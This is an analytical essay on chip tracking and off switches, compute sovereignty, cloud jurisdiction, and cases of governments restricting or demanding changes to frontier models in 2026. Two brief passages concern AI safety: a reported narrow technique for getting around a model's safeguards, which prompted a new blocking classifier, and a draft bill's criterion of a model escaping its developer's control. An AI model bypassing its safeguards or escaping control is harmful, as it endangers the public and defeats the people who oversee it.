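The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had warned them in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it.

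Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia said something different in private. When he discussed the technical details with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster supports the bill, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were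 as powerful as two H100s, those chips would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute.

Nvidia can therefore locate the chips of customers who install its software. This doesn't answer Nvidia's other objection, that smugglers could fool the system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

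Rehman supports the Act but thinks it is too weak. "Periodic" audits may give a data centre time to move anything incriminating, so she wants random visits or very short notice. She also complains that the first deadline is now a year, up from 180 days in the original bill. She says she has no legal background and did not research the subject deeply.

Her point about audits is strong, but surprise audits alone would not be enough. In the Super Micro indictment, which concerns servers that prosecutors say went to China, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and make sure the machines work.

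The one-year deadline is easier to defend for timed signals. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods they describe would take about a year to introduce, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that tracking by timed signals would take two to four years. Inspections need no new technology, so the department could start them much sooner.

### The case against a remote off switch

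Nvidia has a better argument against a remote off switch than against tracking. In August 2025 it called features that track or disable chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. If every chip contained an off switch for American officials, a thief who obtained the key might be able to shut down data centres in many countries, including those that serve hospitals and banks.

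The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar case against location checks. New firmware can always contain mistakes, but the risk is smaller here because a location check only requires the chip to sign a number and includes no command to stop the chip. Security specialists cited by TRT World say that such checks need not weaken a chip's security or expose customers' data.

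Expiring licences have no ordinary off switch, but whoever issues them could stop a chip by letting its licence expire. Part of Petrie and colleagues' design has the same effect. They deliberately make it impossible to trigger the self-destruct circuit remotely, but they suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installed a firmware update about every three months. Anyone who controlled the updates could then shut down every such chip by withholding an update.

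The Chinese government has objected to tracking as well as shut-off. In the summer of 2025, its regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features in the H20, a less powerful chip that it was selling in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Days later, an American official said the US government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to track, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The official's statement gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about later chips, though it didn't show that the H20 contained anything hidden.

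If China refused to buy tracked chips, that would hardly undermine a policy meant to keep the best chips out of China. Losing buyers in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia would matter more. These buyers might accept location checks to get the best chips, but they would have a strong reason to look for another supplier if the United States could disable the chips during a dispute.

### Who holds the keys

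Chip licensing can strengthen or weaken an owner, depending on who controls the keys used to sign the licences. The fund in the invented case owned 30,000 chips but could not stop the model running on them. If the chips needed a new licence every month and the fund signed those licences, it could stop the model within a month by withholding the next one, without entering the building or going to court. The developer might sue, but its model would be off in the meantime.

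Some owners may already track their chips for their own benefit. According to Tom's Hardware, Google tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft. In that case, tracking helps a company that already owns and physically holds the chips.

Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. In the earlier example of pooled chips, licence renewals might need approval from two of the three countries. If country A's police seized the local data centre, B and C could refuse to renew, and the chips would stop working when their licences ran out. But B and C could also do this in an ordinary dispute over money, so A might not agree to host the chips.

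Foster's plan would move control of chips away from their private owners. The proposal, which he described to Reuters in 2025, would prevent chips from starting if they lacked the proper export licence. Nvidia would build the check into its chips. The Malaysian company would still own its chips and keep them in its own building, but it could not start them without permission from BIS and a working check from Nvidia.

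## Data centres owned, run and hosted by different countries

If Microsoft ran the Malaysian company's data centre, the US government could give Microsoft an order in the United States, without having to rely on export licences or on the chips themselves. But Malaysia could send police to the site with the opposite order.

Governments that dislike this position are paying for "sovereign compute", AI infrastructure that they intend to keep under their own authority. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) reports that global spending on sovereign AI will pass $100 billion this year. How much authority a government gains depends on where the data centres are, who runs them and whose chips they use.

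### Territory, provider and chip maker

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the AI chips. They examined nine public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

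ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 "cloud regions", which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models rather than training them. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* sorts the same regions by the provider's nationality.

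| Level | United States | China | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| AI cloud regions its companies run, anywhere | 87 | 39 | 6 |
| Has its own suppliers of AI chips | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU ranks first by the number of AI regions on its territory, with 27, but a distant third by the number its companies own. European companies run six AI regions in total, so foreign companies must run at least 21 of those in the EU. American companies run at least 61 regions outside the United States. American chipmakers supply more than 95% of the world's AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

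This census counts a region once, whether it has a few hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand. The EU can therefore have more regions than the United States and still host less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. The census also leaves out government supercomputers and Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu think the level that matters depends on what a government wants. If it wants its courts to have authority over a data centre, having the data centre on its territory provides much of that authority. Location offers little protection against an export ban, because replacement chips still come from abroad.

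### Jurisdiction through the operator

International law lets a state claim authority over its territory and over its own companies abroad, so a data centre run by a foreign company can be subject to two governments.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, then read the sources themselves. By the third quarter of 2024 they had recorded 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and had noted each operator's home country where they could find it.

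American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment because they included many of the biggest sites. Among projects with a stated AI use, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. Across all projects, those operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the investment, and those operated by domestic companies from other host countries accounted for 11%.

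The largest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment had no known operator. The American share would stay at 48% if none of those projects had an American operator, and rise to 84% if all of them did. Richardson and colleagues also use dollars as a proxy for compute, which most projects don't disclose, and they had little information about China. Their standard search question asked about "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up American projects more readily than small local ones.

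They combine the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the US government has a possible legal claim to about 76%, or 80% for AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 75% of high-performance AI compute in the United States and 14% in China. If American companies operate 56% of the other 11%, the possible US claim covers 81% of that compute, nearly the same as the 80% above.

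A legal claim over 80% of AI compute is much weaker than control of that compute. Richardson and colleagues point out that the state hosting a data centre also has a claim to it, and that the outcome of the competing claims depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. They expect the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host state.

An order to an operator can affect chips that are already installed, which an export licence can't. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators may be the United States' second most far-reaching way to influence AI abroad, after export controls. An ordinary American cloud company has staff, bank accounts and most of its customers at home, so it would find a lawful American order hard to ignore.

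### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The best-known use of this authority is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Congress passed the Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute over Microsoft's refusal to give American prosecutors emails that it kept in Ireland.

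Suppose a German company retrains an open-weight model on its own records and stores the model and the records in Amazon's data centre in Frankfurt. American prosecutors can serve an order on Amazon in the United States, and Amazon can retrieve the files without anyone visiting Frankfurt. The analyst firm theCUBE Research calls the customer's choice of Frankfurt "a geographic preference" rather than a legal barrier. European privacy law may forbid the transfer, in which case Amazon has to break one law or persuade a court to withdraw the order.

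The Act serves criminal investigations, and prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to read a customer's files. It gives the government some power to observe, and perhaps a copy of the retrained weights, but no power to switch off the model or decide what it does. The customer can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, so that Amazon has nothing readable to hand over. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so the weaknesses of confidential computing still apply.

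Choosing a European provider doesn't remove the problem entirely, because each country where a provider does business can act against its operations there. In King v. OVH, a Canadian order required the French cloud company OVH to hand over data it held in the EU, according to ICLE, an American law and economics centre.

### An American campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The plans include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips for OpenAI. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, agreed to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it.

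As the builder, G42 would presumably own at least the buildings. Who would own the chips is less clear, and the answer may vary across the campus. Reuters reported in 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centres there.

The United States attached conditions. American companies would run the data centres, and the UAE would tighten its rules against diverting chips and invest in American data centres of at least the same size. The Decoder notes that the UAE also shut out Chinese technology in exchange for products from Nvidia and Microsoft.

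The most effective US condition may have been the right to approve the chips in stages. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that, a year after the announcement, the US had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42 and none had arrived. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reported that Stargate UAE was still under construction that spring. At that point the Emirati owners had land and unfinished buildings, and the US government decided which chips could be installed there.

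The balance changes once the chips are running. Suppose the two governments quarrel when the campus is finished and serving an OpenAI model from 100,000 chips.

Either the UAE or the United States can stop the model in Abu Dhabi against the other's wishes. The UAE can cut the power, and OpenAI can't prevent that through legal action the same day, although the model would keep running in Texas. The United States can order OpenAI and Oracle to stop the model, and they could probably do so remotely and erase the weights.

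Neither the UAE nor the United States can easily keep the data centre running alone. The UAE could seize the chips and load an open-weight model, but it would not have OpenAI's model unless someone had already copied the weights. It would also lose its supply of replacement chips. If the UAE cut the power, the United States would have no police in Abu Dhabi to restore it.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* describes a possible "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States would rely on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf would rely on American technology. For now, the Gulf probably needs the chips more than American developers need the sites, since most of the developers' compute is in the United States. That could change if they moved much of their training to the Gulf.

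### The strikes of March 2026

Iran had no legal right over any data centre in the Gulf. But on 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, and another in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported that Amazon first said publicly that "objects" had struck its UAE data centre and caused a fire.

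Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). Banking apps stopped working across the UAE, and payment companies and a ride-hailing service also had failures (Tony Blair Institute, *Iran’s attacks on digital infrastructure show why the world needs new technological*). Amazon's ownership of the facilities, its contracts and any licences for its chips did not protect the facilities from the drones.

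However, the drones gave Iran only the power to stop work at those sites. Iran did not learn what the machines were doing or gain any say over it. *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, says Amazon helped customers move to data centres in other regions. The reported failures were in ordinary online services, so they are weak evidence of how an attack would affect a frontier model. An attack on a training cluster would probably harm its developer more, because few other sites could take over the work.

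Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in the UAE about a month after the first strikes, but did not attack it. Even a threat that isn't carried out can affect where companies build. An investment analyst told Liu and Eadicicco that if the war lasted a couple of months, "you have to reassess just about everything".

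Brookings separates the danger of physical attack from the other risks of a foreign site. A host government might demand data or use its position as a bargaining tool, and a treaty can deal with both. But no agreement with the host can guarantee the machines' physical safety, because it wouldn't bind the host's enemies. Stronger buildings, jamming and air defences would help, but Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. Its paper, the first in a series, doesn't yet estimate how likely such attacks are. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has a large data-centre partnership in Saudi Arabia.

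One adviser told Semafor that contracts should allow critical AI systems to move to secure sites in allied countries within minutes. A move that fast is feasible for inference if the second site already has a copy of the weights, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are also considering "digital embassies", data centres on one country's soil that operate under another country's law. Estonia has kept backup copies of government data in Luxembourg on similar terms since the 2010s. A digital embassy would settle in advance whether the host's or the guest's law applies. This would help in a lawsuit and perhaps in a dispute between friendly governments, but it would not stop an attacker who was willing to violate the host's borders.

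### What "sovereign" cloud products change

In Europe, the worry is mostly about orders from US authorities. The EU's June 2026 package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law with four tiers of sovereignty. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the requirements for European ownership and location become stricter as the infrastructure becomes more sensitive. The aim is in effect to restrict non-EU companies, in practice mostly American ones, from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work.

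ICLE opposes excluding providers by nationality and wants the EU to approve data centres faster and expand the electricity grid instead. It cites the OVH case as evidence that European ownership doesn't make data immune from foreign courts. The case does show that the protection is incomplete, but a European company with no business in the United States would still be much harder for an American prosecutor to reach than Amazon.

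American companies already sell products meant to meet these concerns. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sorts the cloud products into three types. It places Amazon's separate European cloud close to the partner-run type, though the two differ in ownership.

| Product | Who owns and runs it | What still depends on the American company |
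| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The American company | Nearly everything, though customers can hold their own encryption keys |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries, with staff who live in the EU | Ownership, and so some exposure to American orders |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS in France | A local company | The cloud software, which in S3NS's case is Google's |
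| Disconnected cloud, mostly for defence and intelligence | Local staff with security clearance, often on the customer's site | The software and, probably, long-term support |

The partner-run cloud changes the legal position most clearly. The French company Thales owns most of S3NS, and S3NS controls administrators' access to the machines. An American order to Google would therefore go to a company that doesn't hold the customer's data. Google could still stop supplying new software, in which case S3NS's system would work at first but slowly become harder to maintain.

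Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often change the form of a country's dependence on American companies without ending it. They point out that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. A company would not need to make that promise if such an order could not affect its product.

They based this conclusion on a survey of what companies publicly offer, and did not observe how a product performed under a real American order. The evidence is still fairly strong for chips and models, because none of the cloud arrangements in the table replaces either. American export controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. OpenAI's programme for governments adapts its models to local languages but doesn't let the buyer inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI has also shelved its Stargate project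 in Britain, and the British government's plans for sovereign AI gave ministers no way to make the company build.

### What title to oil brought

Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the census researchers, has said countries with compute could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) also looks for lessons in the fight for sovereign oil. In that fight, governments took legal ownership of an industry that foreigners knew how to run, and the results varied widely.

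Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. The British technicians left, and Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Production fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. Iranian workers could have produced much more, but the country had few buyers and almost no tankers.

After a coup backed by Britain and the United States in 1953, Iran signed an agreement with a group of Western oil companies. Iran kept legal ownership of the oil and the facilities and received half the profits. The companies ran the main fields and the refinery, sold most of the oil abroad, and largely decided among themselves how much to produce. Ownership had brought Iran more money but little of the control that owners usually have.

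Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. In 1973 it bought a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil. It raised its share to 60% the next year and owned the whole company by 1980. The American partners continued to supply staff and buy oil throughout. Aramco had been training Saudi engineers for decades, and one of them became its president in 1984. By then the government could decide how much oil to produce and had people who could carry out the decision.

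The Gulf states' current approach to AI is closer to Saudi Arabia's approach to oil, since they are investing alongside American companies and learning from them. But an oil field keeps its value while a country trains its engineers, and nobody can move it abroad. AI chips go out of date within a few years, the replacements come from the companies a government would have expropriated, and a developer can move its model to another country over the network. A state that took over an AI campus would therefore have much less time to learn how to use it than one that took over an oil field.

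## How governments have controlled models without owning compute

A state that seizes an AI campus gets machines that soon go out of date, and it may not get a model. Giving orders to the developer may work better. In June 2026 the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn worldwide by sending the company a letter, without using any right over the chips they ran on. The Defense Department had less success when it pressed Anthropic to relax its rules on military use.

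### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials also reportedly asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

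At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

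Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that this did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then spent two weeks working with the government on the problem. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic's tests suggested that several weaker models could do everything Fable had done in the report that alarmed officials, a result the company had an obvious interest in finding. The company also said that government testers agreed its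 safeguards were extremely strong.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, according to wording quoted by Tech Policy Press, it allowed Mythos 5 to be made available again to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved American organisations.

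Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, help from its engineers and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The government had used its influence over the models before Anthropic offered it compute, whereas advocates of compute governance expect a state to gain influence over models through compute.

### Why an export rule applied to a model

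The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal website. This letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

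Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the Commerce Department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second fits poorly because the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

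It is also doubtful whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. American rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This could plausibly cover a foreign engineer who handles the weights. But an ordinary user never sees the weights or the code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's answers as a release of its technology. BIS's old advice on renting out computing power supported the same view.

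The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing an ordinary program's source code from the finished program. An expert can sometimes do that, yet giving a foreigner the finished program does not count as a deemed export. The analogy is fair, but a court might treat distillation differently if it proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

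In Loveless, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer defends the government. The lawyer argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, so officials who feared that foreigners could get dangerous abilities from the model were right to stop access before settling the technical argument.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Whether the department has the authority to issue such an order for the next model therefore remains an open question.

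### Amazon's part

According to an Associated Press article in Newsday, the report that led to the order came from researchers at Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic and is its "primary cloud computing provider". It is less clear who took the report to the government. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of it. Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company raised its concerns with senior officials, but does not name the company. It may have been Amazon, but that would not show that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn.

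Amazon's researchers found the problem by using the model, which they could have done without Amazon owning any of the chips. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it could not use them to make Anthropic withdraw the model. Amazon could have cut off Anthropic's compute, but that would have interrupted everything Anthropic ran on Amazon's machines, while Fable could have continued on other suppliers' chips. The government's letter was more precise and far-reaching than anything Amazon could have done with its hardware, because it stopped two models everywhere and left the rest running.

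### The dispute with the Defense Department

The Commerce Department had wanted tighter safeguards, but the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove some of its restrictions.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

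In February 2026 Amodei said publicly that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

The Act, which dates from 1950, lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. It is much less clear that the government could use it to make a developer retrain a model. The rules for such orders let a company refuse to supply something it doesn't normally supply, and Anthropic could have argued that this covered a Claude without its restrictions. The department used the label instead, so nobody has tested the argument.

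Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The department could then remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government could still use Claude.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal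 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Much of the Washington ruling concerns who can alter a model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper after delivery with Claude Gov, its version for government. But the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Owning the chips would not have solved the department's problem, because Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into the model.

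On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, saying the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

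Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the surviving designation remains in force.

The department has been able to stop using Claude but not to obtain it on its own terms. One reason is that it had less leverage over Anthropic than the Commerce Department did. Its $200 million contract was worth about five days of the rent Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, although the ban on contractors added to the pressure. The Commerce Department, by contrast, could block most of the world from using Anthropic's newest product.

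The two departments also made opposite demands. Anthropic was willing to add a safeguard it thought unnecessary, but not to remove safeguards it considered essential. Its quick cooperation in June is therefore weak evidence that it would obey an equally powerful order to do something it thought dangerous.

### A request to OpenAI and the EU's new powers

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of customers. The Associated Press described them as government-approved. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. No law required the limit, but the Commerce Department had sent its letter to Anthropic only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen to a developer that refused.

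The European Commission has had formal power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

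These powers cover an American developer even if all its chips are in Texas, because they depend on the developer wanting to do business in Europe. A developer that gave up the European market could keep running its model elsewhere.

The Commission also has to learn about a danger before it can act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that it is unclear what counts as serious. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the Commission about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

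### Amodei's proposals for a power to block training

When Anthropic objected to the June directive, it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It has since changed its proposals for that process considerably.

The company's framework of June 2026 would let a government agency block dangerous models before release, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. According to The Decoder, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Training compute would help decide which companies the law covered, but the agency would have no rights over the chips.

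A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was much narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*).

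Anthropic's draft bill would not have allowed the letter of 12 June, because no judge had approved it. If Anthropic was right about how little Fable's flaw revealed, the risk would also have fallen far below the bill's threshold. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, cites reporters who noted that the thresholds were high and that a company subject to the law had written them.

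On 30 November Amodei proposed something broader. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules:

- Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
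- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily, though its trial waiting period is only 14 days. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

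A power to block training would let a government act before there was a finished model to copy. Evaluators inside the company could tell the government when a training run began, so it would not necessarily need to monitor data centres. But this approach works only for developers who let evaluators in. Amodei's plan relies on orders to developers at home, but to slow Chinese developers he wants to control compute by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending its remote access to data centres.

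President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Given the seat counts in Lau and colleagues, an override would need every Democrat and at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The podcaster Rob Wiblin doubts that enough of them would support strong rules without another shocking incident.

### The five powers in each case

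| Power | Fable 5 directive | Supply-chain designation | GPT-5.6 request | EU Commission | Amodei's November proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the model | Ended access to both models worldwide | Only in the department's systems and its contractors' work for it | Delayed general release | Can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | Could block training or deployment |
| Observe it | Won a promise of early access to later models | None | Saw the model's abilities before release | Can demand documents and run tests | Compulsory tests, and evaluators inside the company |
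| Direct its use | Chose who could use Mythos 5 | Failed to win all lawful uses | Influenced who could use it first | Can require limits on risky uses | Could delay its use in AI research |
| Alter it | Led Anthropic to add a safeguard | Failed to remove two restrictions | None | Can require changes that reduce a serious risk | Could make better safeguards a condition of training |
| Keep copies from spreading | Barred sending the models abroad without a licence | None | None | Can enforce a duty to secure the weights | Stronger protection for the weights |

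Every change to a model described in these entries depended on the developer's engineers. No government altered a model directly, which would have required the weights and people who understood them.

### If the developer had refused

Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours, although it thought the government was mistaken. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale. The case shows that one large American developer with a lot to lose would follow an order it disagreed with, but not what the government could have done if the company had refused.

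The company could have challenged the order in court. It had several good arguments about whether model access is an export, and it could have asked a judge to suspend the order during the case. The dispute with the Defense Department shows that such resistance can partly work. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, but it has won one case and lost the other, and the department has stopped using its products.

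Open defiance would have been much riskier. Deliberately breaking American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic's leaders live where police could arrest them. If they had kept Fable running, the government could have turned to Anthropic's compute suppliers, perhaps with letters like the one it sent Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all American and would probably have obeyed.

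The cloud companies might have had to close Anthropic's accounts, since they can't easily stop one model without the developer's help. That would also have stopped Anthropic's other models on their machines. A government may need power over compute only when a developer refuses an order. Compute then gives it a cruder way to enforce the order, provided that the chips are within its jurisdiction or belong to companies that will obey it. No American developer has yet defied such an order, so the evidence that governments can control AI companies by orders alone comes only from developers that cooperated.

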